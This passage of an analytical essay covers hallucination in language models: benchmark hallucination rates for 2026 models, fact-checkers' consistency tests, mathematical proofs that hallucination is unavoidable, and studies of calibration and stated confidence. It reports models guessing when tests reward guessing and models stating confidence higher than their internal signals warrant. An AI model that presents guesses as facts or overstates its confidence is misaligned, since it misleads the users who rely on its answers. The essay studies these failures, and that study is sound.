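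The two models took slightly different versions of the test. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original question set with version 1.1. It removed questions that had become too easy or that it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors. Net scores were 2 points lower on average, with a median drop of 0.6. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

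Removing easy questions distorts accuracy and the net score more than it distorts the hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines 10. Removing 20 of the questions it got right lowers its accuracy from 60% to 50% and its net score from 30 to 12.5. Its hallucination rate stays at 75%, or 30 of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly.

The new and corrected questions could still affect the rate. For example, if the old reference answer was wrong, a model that gave the true answer was counted as hallucinating. But such changes can hardly explain a fall from 91% to 4%, since other leading models had rates of 50% or more on the same new version. Developers are also unlikely to have trained their models on the published questions, since Artificial Analysis found that net scores on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points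 across 86 models.

Greater knowledge does not explain the fall either. Argon failed to give a fully correct answer to about 52 of every 100 questions, but it gave a false answer to only about two of those 52.

About 96% of Argon's definite answers were right. If it had simply become more cautious and declined questions at random, it should have been able to get roughly 96% of those right too, which is implausible because no other model on the test had an accuracy above 68%. It is far more likely that Argon mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, so on this test, at least, it behaved as if it knew which questions it could answer.

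A model could also behave like that in a shallower way. It might learn that its answers about, say, the version numbers of software libraries are usually wrong, and decline all such questions without using any information about its own state. A person who never follows cricket does something similar by refusing every question about cricket. This is a crude awareness of one's ignorance, because it doesn't help separate the cricket questions one could answer from those one couldn't. To find out which kind Argon has, researchers would have to make it answer the questions it declined, then check whether it did worse on them than on questions of the same type that it had chosen to answer. The same experiment would show how many of the declined questions Argon could have answered correctly.

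*Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) presents the rise in hallucination rate from Argon's 4% to Carbon's 11% as a trade-off. The trade-off was mild, since Carbon gave about 10 more right answers than Argon per 100 questions and 2 or 3 more wrong ones. Around four in five of the additional answers were therefore right. That is a somewhat lower share than for Carbon's answers overall, but the additional answers would still clearly raise its score under a rule that weighs right and wrong answers equally. Carbon has probably stored more facts and also answers at a lower level of confidence.

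How Google achieved the original fall is unclear. Franzen writes that the company released no technical report with Carbon and did not say whether the Gemini 4 models have a new architecture. A new form of feedback in post-training would explain the results, since it could reward abstention when a guess is likely to be wrong. A separate check on each answer before the model gives it would also explain them. These explanations would have different implications for what the model itself can recognise, and outsiders cannot choose between them from the scores.

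### No common trend among developers

Other companies' models did not follow the same pattern as Google's. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted in September that OpenAI's new flagship hallucinated significantly less than its predecessor. In October, Artificial Analysis measured its hallucination rate at 50%, the same as that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The rate rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for that model and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra was also second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so it was another model with high accuracy that guessed more often than not when it lacked the answer.

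The next table gives approximate results per 100 questions for some of the models mentioned above. The first three results are from the original version of the test, and the others are from version 1.1. "Neither" covers abstentions and partial answers, and the last column excludes partial answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
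| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | 42% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 93% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, and Claude Fable 5.1 each made about 22 false statements, but Haiku's hallucination rate is 26% and Fable 5.1's is 69%. The rates differ because each is the number of false statements divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right, which was 84 for Haiku and only 32 for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was more reliable overall, with 76% of its answers right compared with 42% of Haiku's, although the hallucination rates alone would suggest that Anthropic's models had become much less reliable in a year.

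The highest accuracy score rose from 39% in November 2025 to 68% a year later, even though Artificial Analysis removed easy questions in the meantime. Hallucination rates now vary more between models. The lowest rate fell from 26% at the launch to 4% a year later, but several of the most accurate models still have rates between 50% and 70%. Cohere's Command A+ has the third-lowest rate, 14%, so low rates are not confined to Google.

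This is roughly what Kalai and colleagues' account would lead one to expect if developers have made different choices about whether to reward guessing.

### What the rates mean for the two predictions

The strong prediction rules out any large fall in hallucination rates under the present design, so one model with a much lower rate is enough to refute it, even though many others still guess. Argon looks like such a model. It answered questions that experts find hard, without search, and its rate was less than a twentieth of Gemini 3 Flash's earlier rate.

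A defender of the prediction could reply that Google may have abandoned the present design, since it has not said what it changed. The defender could also point out that Carbon takes in images, speech and video, so it has not learned only from text. But Gemini 3 Flash took in all of these too, and it had one of the highest rates on the test. If Google did make a deeper change, the defender would need to say what it was and why it gave the model the connection to the world, or the representation of truth, that earlier models lacked, because otherwise "the present design" would just mean any design that still hallucinates.

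The other reply, from Ackermann and Emanuilov, is that developers can only mask hallucination, and that errors suppressed in one place will come back in another. AA-Omniscience can't rule this out because it consists of short-answer questions, which are the easiest to decline. A model that abstains well on them may still invent details in a long essay or conversation. Schulman, too, expected long answers to be harder to fix than simple ones. So the fall in measured rates refutes the strong prediction for short factual questions, but the prediction remains open for longer answers.

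The weak prediction, that some hallucinations will remain, has clearly held, as both sides expected. Even Argon gave false answers to about 2% of questions.

Testing Mácha's argument requires something in between. He holds that we can't interpret models as having beliefs because their falsehoods are so pervasive. In 2025, more than half of GPT-5's definite answers on this test were false, but this is weak support for his premise because the designers chose difficult questions. We would still credit a historian with beliefs if she failed an examination in tax law and organic chemistry. By late 2026 the premise was hard to defend even on the difficult questions, since about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's definite answers were right, as were nearly all of Argon's. Davidson's principle also requires a speaker to be mostly consistent, which AA-Omniscience doesn't measure because models answer each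 question only once.

The optimists' record is mixed too. Sutskever expected feedback to teach models to stop making things up. The Gemini 4 models suggest that some form of training or design can come close to this, at least for short answers, though it took until 2026 and happened at only a few companies. His other idea, that a model which understands the world well enough already has what it needs to stop, fits the results less well. Fable 5.1 had more correct information than any other model listed on the page, but it guessed on most of what it didn't know. The test suggests that models, like people, can know a lot without recognizing what they don't know.

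### Consistency on easier questions

Hard questions show what a model does when it lacks an answer, but testing whether it reliably gives the answers it has takes easier ones. Full Fact, an independent British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff then graded the responses to 22 of them by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested public issues such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* lists five criteria: accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, whether the information is current, balance on matters of democratic importance, and whether a chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and when the question is reworded.

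Many of the answers were accurate, and none of the chatbots repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. The few consistency failures were clear. In one, a chatbot abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

If a chatbot answers a question wrongly on Sunday and correctly on Monday, it had access to the right information on both days, unless Monday's answer was a lucky guess or it looked something up in between. The mistake is then an error despite knowledge, like the false claim that Galileo influenced Aristotle. It is stranger than that claim, though, because the wording of a trick question can mislead a speaker, and here the wording was the same on both days. People also vary from day to day, but a person who correctly states the voting age on Monday would rarely have got it wrong the day before. If chatbots often make such errors on questions they usually answer correctly,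 that would be better evidence against a humanlike grasp of facts than any number of wrong birthdays. A handful of cases among 22 questions is too few to show that they do.

The net score on AA-Omniscience cannot show this sort of instability. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models through the test ten times and thought one run was enough because the scores barely changed. But the total can stay the same even when individual answers change from run to run.

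The most common faults Full Fact found were less dramatic. Chatbots gave outdated figures as current or missed policy changes. When rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several chatbots stated one nation's rule as though it applied everywhere. If a reader in Glasgow is given the English rule without a hedge, the answer is false but looks reasonable because it is true in England. Bender predicted in 2023 that as models improved, their remaining errors would become harder for readers to notice. These errors fit her prediction, but Full Fact would need comparable results from earlier chatbots to show that such mistakes now make up a larger share of the total.

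## Proofs that language models must hallucinate

Even Gemini 4 Argon gave some false answers, and several mathematical results appear to show that no language model can avoid them completely. The assumptions of these proofs matter as much as their conclusions, because if a proof required the premise that a model's words refer to nothing, it would give deflationists the connection between missing reference and error that their own argument lacked.

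The statistical proofs measure false statements as a share of everything a model produces, so their error rates are not comparable with the hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, which exclude true answers from the total.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study facts that follow no pattern, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why. A phone keyboard predicts well when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", because people often write that. But a program that makes up whole sentences about what named people ate for lunch will almost always be wrong, because far more such sentences are false than true. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and Kalai and Vempala ask how many falsehoods a good predictor has to produce.

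Kalai and Vempala assume ideal conditions in which the world never changes, the training text contains no errors, and nobody misleads the model with a trick question. They also assume that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated in their sense if the pieces of information it produces with a given probability appear about that often, on average, in the kind of text it learned from. Since new facts keep appearing in that kind of text, a calibrated model has to produce some statements it has never seen.

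Alan Turing devised a method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, for estimating the chance that the next item in a sample will be of a kind not yet seen. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 birthday notices, and 200 of them are each about a person who appears in no other notice. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next notice will be about someone new is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. If we remove one notice at random and treat it as the next to arrive, its subject is new only if that person appears in none of the remaining notices, which is true for 200 of the 1,000.

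About 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements will therefore be about birthdays it has not seen. It has no information about those dates, so it will get about one in 365 right, and its error rate on birthdays will be close to 20%. The exact bound subtracts a term for any miscalibration and two corrections, which are small if the training set is large and falsehoods far outnumber facts.

The bound does not cover facts that follow a rule, such as 572 being less than 120,523, or facts that the training text repeats. Kalai and Vempala expect most references to books and articles to appear several times in that text, because authors list them on their own web pages and indexes copy them. Many court cases presumably appear several times too, so the invented citations that embarrassed lawyers may need another explanation. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may have too little capacity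 to store every citation. Despite their paper's title, they warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because post-training can reduce it by making a model less calibrated.

### Producing true statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues extended this result in 2025 to errors of every kind. They start from the idea that a system that can produce only valid statements must in some sense be able to tell valid statements from invalid ones. To measure that ability, they define a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from the training source, which by assumption contains only valid statements, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Their theorem is

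err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where

- V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| are the sizes of these sets;
- err is the probability that the base model produces a statement in E;
- err_iiv is the share of items on the Is-It-Valid test that the model misjudges, if it accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E| and rejects the rest;
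- δ is a measure of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the source text that those statements make up.

One of the two ways a model can fail the test is by accepting a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, because the |E| errors share half of the test equally. The model accepts a statement only if it produces that statement with a probability above 1/|E|. Each false statement it accepts therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

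The model can also reject true statements. Suppose the true statements it rejects make up a share r of the source text, and so r/2 of the test. The model must give all the statements it rejects, true and false, a total probability of at least r − δ. At most |V| of them are true, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the true ones account for at most |V|/|E|, which is very little. Falsehoods therefore get at least r − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

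Suppose a model misjudges 10% of the test items on birthdays, and δ is 0.01. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so

err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 1/364 − 0.01 ≈ 0.187.

The model will produce a false birthday at least 18.7% of the time. If "I don't know" counts as a second valid response for each person, the middle term becomes 2/364 and the bound falls to about 18.5%.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave the accepted statements a total probability of 70% when they made up 80% of the source text, training would push their probabilities up, because that would make the model a better predictor. For birthdays missing from the training text, the theorem gives nearly the same bound as before. If 20% of 100 million training examples are about people who appear only once, a perfectly calibrated model's error rate is almost certain to be at least 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe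 a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 20%, so the bound could not be much higher.

The theorem also covers facts that follow a pattern the model is too weak to learn. Trigram models, an older kind of language model, predicted each word from the two before it. Such a model should finish "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind", but in both cases it can use only the words "out of", so it will be wrong at least half the time. A better model solves this problem, but no model can learn a birthday from text that doesn't contain it.

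The two proofs depend only on how well the model can separate truths from falsehoods and how closely its output matches the source. Neither has a premise about reference. Neither depends on the model predicting one word at a time, since people also speak one word at a time, as Kalai and colleagues point out.

### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

Post-training could teach a model to abstain on birthdays it has not seen. Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to do so because developers want high scores on tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule a guess can never lower the score, so a model that abstains whenever it lacks the answer will rank below an otherwise identical model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit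 for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

They propose that the instructions for each question state a confidence threshold t. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose chance of being right is c, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if c is greater than t. With t = 0.9, an error costs 9 points. A model that is 60% confident can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points if it answers, so it should abstain. Under ordinary grading it can expect 0.6 points and should guess. The net score on AA-Omniscience, which deducts one point for an error, corresponds to t = 0.5. It discourages wild guesses, but a model that is 60% confident still gains by answering.

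This argument explains hallucination by incentives and does not prove that it is inevitable. The mathematics shows that guessing is the best strategy on such tests, while the claim that the tests caused today's models to guess is a plausible historical hypothesis. The explanation applies equally well to people. A chemistry student who understands every word of an exam question will guess if blanks earn nothing. Kalai and colleagues remark that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, whereas models always behave as if they were taking a test.

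### A truth chosen to contradict every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the stronger claim that hallucination cannot be eliminated from any language model. They treat a model as a program that returns an output for every input, and truth as a function f that assigns one correct output to each input. They define a model as hallucinating if, however long it trains, it still differs from f on some input.

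The proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. All the models of some broad class, at every stage of their training, go in one infinite list, and all possible questions go in another. The table shows how such lists might begin, with made-up answers.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
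| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

The bottom row reverses the answers in bold, so Model 1 is wrong about question 1, Model 2 is wrong about question 2, and so on. Every model therefore makes at least one mistake. Xu and colleagues also construct a world in which every model makes infinitely many mistakes, by making the true answer to each question n differ from the answers of Models 1 through n.

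In this argument, the truth depends on the models' answers. The correct answer to question 1 is "no" only because Model 1 outputs "yes". The theorem therefore shows that every model fails to learn some possible set of truths, but not that the truth about birthdays or court cases is such a set. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which repeats the argument, acknowledges that the argument needs a true answer defined independently of the list of models. In the version by Xu and colleagues, a program can also compute f, so some program outside the list answers every question in that world correctly. That program need not refer to anything, and it would fail in some other world.

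A model can also make infinitely many mistakes without making them often. If it was wrong only about questions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would make infinitely many mistakes, but only 100 in the first 10,000 questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this objection in its title. How often users see an error depends on which questions they ask.

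Xu and colleagues also list tasks that need more computing time than existing models have. One is to write out every string of a given length in a two-letter alphabet. There are 8 such strings of length 3 and more than a quadrillion of length 50. A person could understand this task and still give up or make a slip halfway through. If a program could in principle reproduce a person's answers, the diagonal theorem would apply to that person too.

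### What abstention costs

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the diagonal argument does not apply to a model that never answers. But a silent model is useless, so the interesting question is how much a model can answer without ever being wrong. Imamura (2026) answers this for yes-or-no questions in mathematics in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*.

Given a consistent set of axioms for ordinary arithmetic, no program that always finishes can say "yes" to every statement the axioms prove and "no" to every statement they refute. A program that never errs must therefore abstain on some statements that have a proof or a refutation. The limit depends on the subject, since a program can correctly answer every question about arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. Imamura's proof relies only on the program's inputs and outputs, so it covers neural networks and hand-written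 rules alike. It gives no estimate of how often real chatbots err.

A related group of papers studies the conflict between making only valid statements (validity) and covering the full range of valid statements (breadth). Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan began this work with *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). They imagine an adversary who picks a "language", an infinite set of valid strings, from a known collection of candidates. The adversary reveals examples one at a time, and after each example an algorithm must produce a new string. The algorithm succeeds if it eventually produces only valid strings.

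Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can succeed for any collection of languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even though it usually can't identify the language the adversary picked. It succeeds by keeping to a narrow candidate that fits the examples. Suppose the candidates are the multiples of 2, of 4 and of 8, and the examples so far are 16, 24 and 40. An algorithm that gives only multiples of 8 is right whichever candidate the adversary picked. But if the language is the multiples of 2, the algorithm leaves out three quarters of it until further examples rule out the narrower candidates. In harder cases, it may never cover more than a negligible part of the language.

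*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) proved that a large class of algorithms cannot combine validity with full breadth when they cannot identify the language. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) concluded that the conflict is inherent under every definition of breadth proposed by then. Those definitions were demanding, and *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) showed that the conflict is much milder if the algorithm only has to produce some positive fraction of the language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that researchers have since raised the guaranteed fraction to one half. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary's examples may use up the other half.

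Panigrahi and colleagues then let the algorithm keep making mistakes for ever, as real models do, and limit only how often it makes them. For every error rate above zero, they construct an uncountable collection of languages on which an algorithm can achieve that rate but no lower. They also construct a collection on which an adversary can prevent any algorithm from producing even one correct string. The lowest possible error rate thus depends on how many possibilities the examples leave open. The strings in these proofs have no meaning, so the results cannot depend on whether the algorithm understands meaning.

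### New statements and limited memory

Kalai and Vempala's bound leaves open whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that within the same framework it can't, unless it only repeats its training data. They call a model innovative if it gives any probability to statements outside that data. Suppose a world contains at most 1,000 facts and a million possible statements are missing from the training data. Each of those statements has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being true, so if 30% of an innovative model's output is new, then on average at least 29.97% of its output is false.

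The proof depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that a "fact" is anything the training source could have produced, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it says something true that Wikipedia leaves out. The second is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays, but not for statements that follow from what the model has read. For example, a model that has read that Anna is older than Ben and Ben is older than Carl can conclude that Anna is older than Carl. The second assumption excludes such facts, which are the ones understanding should help with most.

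Das and Srivastava tested how far the result depends on its assumptions by training very simple word-prediction models on 2,350 customer reviews. The more often a model produced new text, the more often human and AI judges decided that its output could not be a review. The results are weak evidence about invented birthdays, because the judges did not check facts and the models were far simpler than a chatbot. Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

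A model can also hallucinate when it has seen all the relevant facts. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, imagine a model that has seen a complete list of facts, without errors, and only has to say which statements are on it. It would never hallucinate if it remembered the list perfectly, but its memory is limited. The model is like a doorkeeper who can't memorise a long guest list and might instead remember a short code for each name, such as the initials and the number of letters. Every guest gets in, and so does any stranger whose name has the same code as a guest's. Longer codes keep out more strangers but take more memory.

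Guo and Li prove that, under a standard training loss, a model with limited memory does best by giving the same high confidence to all the facts and to a fraction q of the falsehoods. Forgetting some of the facts, or giving doubtful statements a middling score, would be less efficient. This strategy requires log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact, so with 10 bits per fact, q is about one in 1,000, and every additional bit halves it. Even a rate of one in 1,000 can produce many errors, because there are so many plausible falsehoods. Each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, so the model would give high confidence to roughly 36 false birthdays for every 100 people.

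A stricter confidence threshold does not solve the problem. Under the optimal strategy these falsehoods have the same score as the facts, so any threshold that excludes them excludes the facts too. More generally, a model with fixed memory can accept fewer falsehoods only by rejecting more truths.

Guo and Li trained small networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters, and the networks did give some false strings as much confidence as true ones. They also fine-tuned a pretrained language model on 10,000 book identification numbers and, in separate runs, on random numbers. In both cases the model used 14% to 22% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors it made, so its earlier training on ordinary text did not help it avoid the trade-off.

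This theorem could explain the invented court cases better than Kalai and Vempala's bound does, because it applies even to facts that appear often in the training text. But nobody knows how much memory a large model devotes to court cases, so the theorem does not predict how many cases the model will invent. Guo and Li add that an external store of documents removes the limit, since the model no longer has to hold everything in its own memory.

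### Errors without reference, and accuracy without understanding

The statistical proofs bear on the dispute over understanding as follows:

1. They concern a learner that has seen only some of the facts, or cannot store them all, and has no way to work out the rest.
2. They assume nothing about whether the learner's words refer to things.
3. Any learner in the same position, with the same pattern of output, must therefore make these errors, whether or not its words refer.
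4. So the errors are about equally probable on both hypotheses, and they are hardly any evidence that a model's words lack reference.

Suppose a clerk knows what birthdays are. Her employer gives her the 1,000 birthday notices and asks for 1,000 more with the same mixture of familiar and unfamiliar people. She has no other records, so she has to invent about 200 dates, and nearly all of them will be wrong. Her words refer to people and dates as well as anyone's do, and she can represent any proposition she likes. Explaining her errors therefore requires neither a failure of reference nor Mácha's premise that models have no representation of propositions.

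She would know that she was making the dates up, however, and would leave them out if she cared about accuracy. A deflationist could therefore object that a system required to be calibrated doesn't aim at truth, because it must imitate its source even where it has no information. This is a fair point about base models, since pretraining rewards that imitation, but it concerns what the models aim at, not what their words refer to. It applies less clearly to assistants, because post-training can make a model abstain where the source text would have supplied a date.

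Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates, made of a calculator and a database of questions with correct answers. It can handle questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else. They use this example to show that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their theorem allows such a system because it is badly calibrated, answering "I don't know" far more often than people do in ordinary text.

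The database makes no errors, even though it understands no chemistry. Its builders checked the answers, gave it enough memory to store them exactly, and stopped it from saying anything new.

### The reply that a person can go and check

Deflationists can reply that these proofs fix the learner's evidence in advance, while people can usually get more. Someone who doesn't know Adam Kalai's birthday can ask him, and a lawyer who half remembers a case can look it up.

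Xu and colleagues say that their main theorem does not apply to a model that receives information about the truth from outside its training examples, such as from a database. Das and Srivastava interpret hallucination as the result of producing new statements without feedback on whether they are true, and suggest that feedback could reduce it without stopping the model from producing new statements. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* does not settle what information, beyond correct examples, would allow an algorithm to combine validity with breadth.

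The reply is right that people differ from closed-book models, but the difference is in their access to evidence. A prisoner whose only reading is old newspapers can't check them either, and still understands them. A short program that looks up every date in the civil registry before printing it does check its statements, but no one would credit it with understanding. The closed-book model lacks Reynolds's corrective control, which is separate from reference.

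Besides having the means to check, people notice when they need to. A person asks Kalai for his birthday because she notices that she doesn't know it. A model with a search engine also has to notice when it doesn't know something, unless its developers make it look up every answer.

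## Whether models can tell what they do not know

To know when to look something up, a model needs some signal of how likely its own answer is to be right. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. This disagreement was such a signal, because it gave reason to distrust all three. But the model stated each date without expressing doubt, so having such a signal and using it may be separate abilities.

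### Calibration and discrimination

A calibrated confidence score matches the share of answers that are right. To measure any mismatch, researchers usually sort answers into groups with similar confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b of the N answers fall in group b. Suppose a model gives half its answers 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half 60% and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

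Yona and colleagues describe a model that gives every answer a confidence score of 0.6. If 60% of the answers are right, the score is perfectly calibrated, but it lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A constant score ties every pair, and ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

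People can correct a model's calibration without learning anything new about individual answers. If a model is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, they can read "90%" as "70%". *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a correction of this kind, applied to the confidence four models stated in words, cut their calibration errors from between 0.16 and 0.27 to at most 0.032. The models' AUROCs, which measure how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones, were between 0.53 and 0.60 and could not improve, because relabelling the scores leaves their order unchanged.

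Confidence signals with equally low calibration error can differ greatly in discrimination, which is how well they sort answers into groups that differ in accuracy. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers and an internal signal. All three had calibration errors of about 0.04, but agreement among answers was more than twice as good as stated confidence at discrimination, although the pooled figures come from somewhat different questions for each signal. Discrimination is therefore a better measure than calibration error of how well a model can tell what it does not know.

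### Early evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), the first large study of the subject, tested Anthropic's base models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the large models gave to the letters were well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with size. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got worse. The models chose that option too rarely. They were much worse at recognising that no listed answer was right than at comparing the listed answers.

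Kadavath and colleagues then asked the models to answer open questions and estimate the probability that their own answers were true. Without examples, the models mostly gave probabilities near 50%. With 20 worked examples, the estimates became reasonably calibrated, and they improved again on short questions when the model could compare its answer with several others it had produced. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than at judging their own.

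In a third experiment, researchers trained the models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the target. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86. Without further training, the same predictor scored 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.61 on a story-completion test and 0.62 on mathematical word problems. Its calibration on unfamiliar tasks was also often poor.

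OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's calibration before and after post-training. On part of a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the base model's confidence generally matched its chance of being right. Post-training made this match significantly worse, as Habib later complained. GPT-4 may still have kept much of its information about which answers to doubt. Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same problem in their own assistant, and raising the temperature to 2.5 largely restored calibration on three tests, so much of that information had survived in that model.

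Such figures have since become scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Calibration over meanings

Multiple-choice tests measure the probability of a single letter, but a chatbot can word the same answer in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore measured a model's confidence in the meaning of an answer. They sampled 50 responses to each question and used another model to group them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. They ran more than 650 such evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions.

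Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many of the assistants were overconfident. A comparison of three related models suggests that preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, is responsible. The base model and a version trained on example answers were both fairly well calibrated, but a version that also went through preference training was not. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that, for another small model with identical training data, imitating examples preserved calibration, while both preference training and reinforcement learning damaged it.

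Nakkiran and colleagues explain the base models' calibration as a by-product of learning to predict text, since correcting a miscalibrated probability makes a model a better predictor. But to correct its confidence in the meaning of an answer, the model must have information, before it produces the first word, about how likely it is to give each possible answer.

Perfect calibration is provably equivalent to having no improvement of this kind left to make. That pretraining reaches this point is a conjecture with partial proofs and experimental support. In one experiment, base models received a little extra training to predict the distribution of their own answers to school mathematics problems. The models that learned this easily were also better calibrated.

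The explanation also predicts that a model's confidence will not match its accuracy when it works through a hard problem in writing, because it usually has no information about its final answer until it finishes the reasoning. In the mathematics tests, base models that reasoned this way became underconfident. Their most common answer to a school problem was nearly always right, but it appeared in only a modest share of the 50 attempts.

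### What stated confidence measures

Chatbot users rarely see 50 samples or any token probabilities, so they depend on the confidence the model states in its answer. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) finds that reasoning models overstate their confidence on factual questions, in one case giving 90 for a wrong answer. A probe of their internal activations gives calibrated scores, which shows that the models contain better information than they report. Training a 14-billion-parameter model to state the probe's scores reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.178 to 0.024 on familiar kinds of question and from 0.542 to 0.113 on unfamiliar ones.

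Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asks what a model's stated confidence measures, if not its chance of being right. He adapts an experiment on rats. The rats choose between two ports according to a smell, then decide whether to wait for a reward or give up. In his version, a model answers a question and rates its confidence. Later it sees its answer again and decides whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". The model is not told about this second stage before it gives the rating.

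Four models that did not write out their reasoning rated their confidence on a verbal scale. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for probabilities computed from the answer tokens. The ratings predicted whether a model would later stand by its answer much better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The same was true of four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. Across all the tests, the AUROC of stated confidence was on average 0.16 higher for predicting the model's later decision than for predicting whether its answer was right.

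Confidence ratings that were only rough estimates of correctness would still predict a model's decisions almost perfectly if the model simply withheld every answer rated below some cutoff. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed from the ratings whatever the token probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted the decisions of the models without written reasoning (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Stated confidence thus seems to reflect how ready a model is to commit to an answer, and this readiness seems only loosely connected to the evidence for the answer.

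### The cost of abstention

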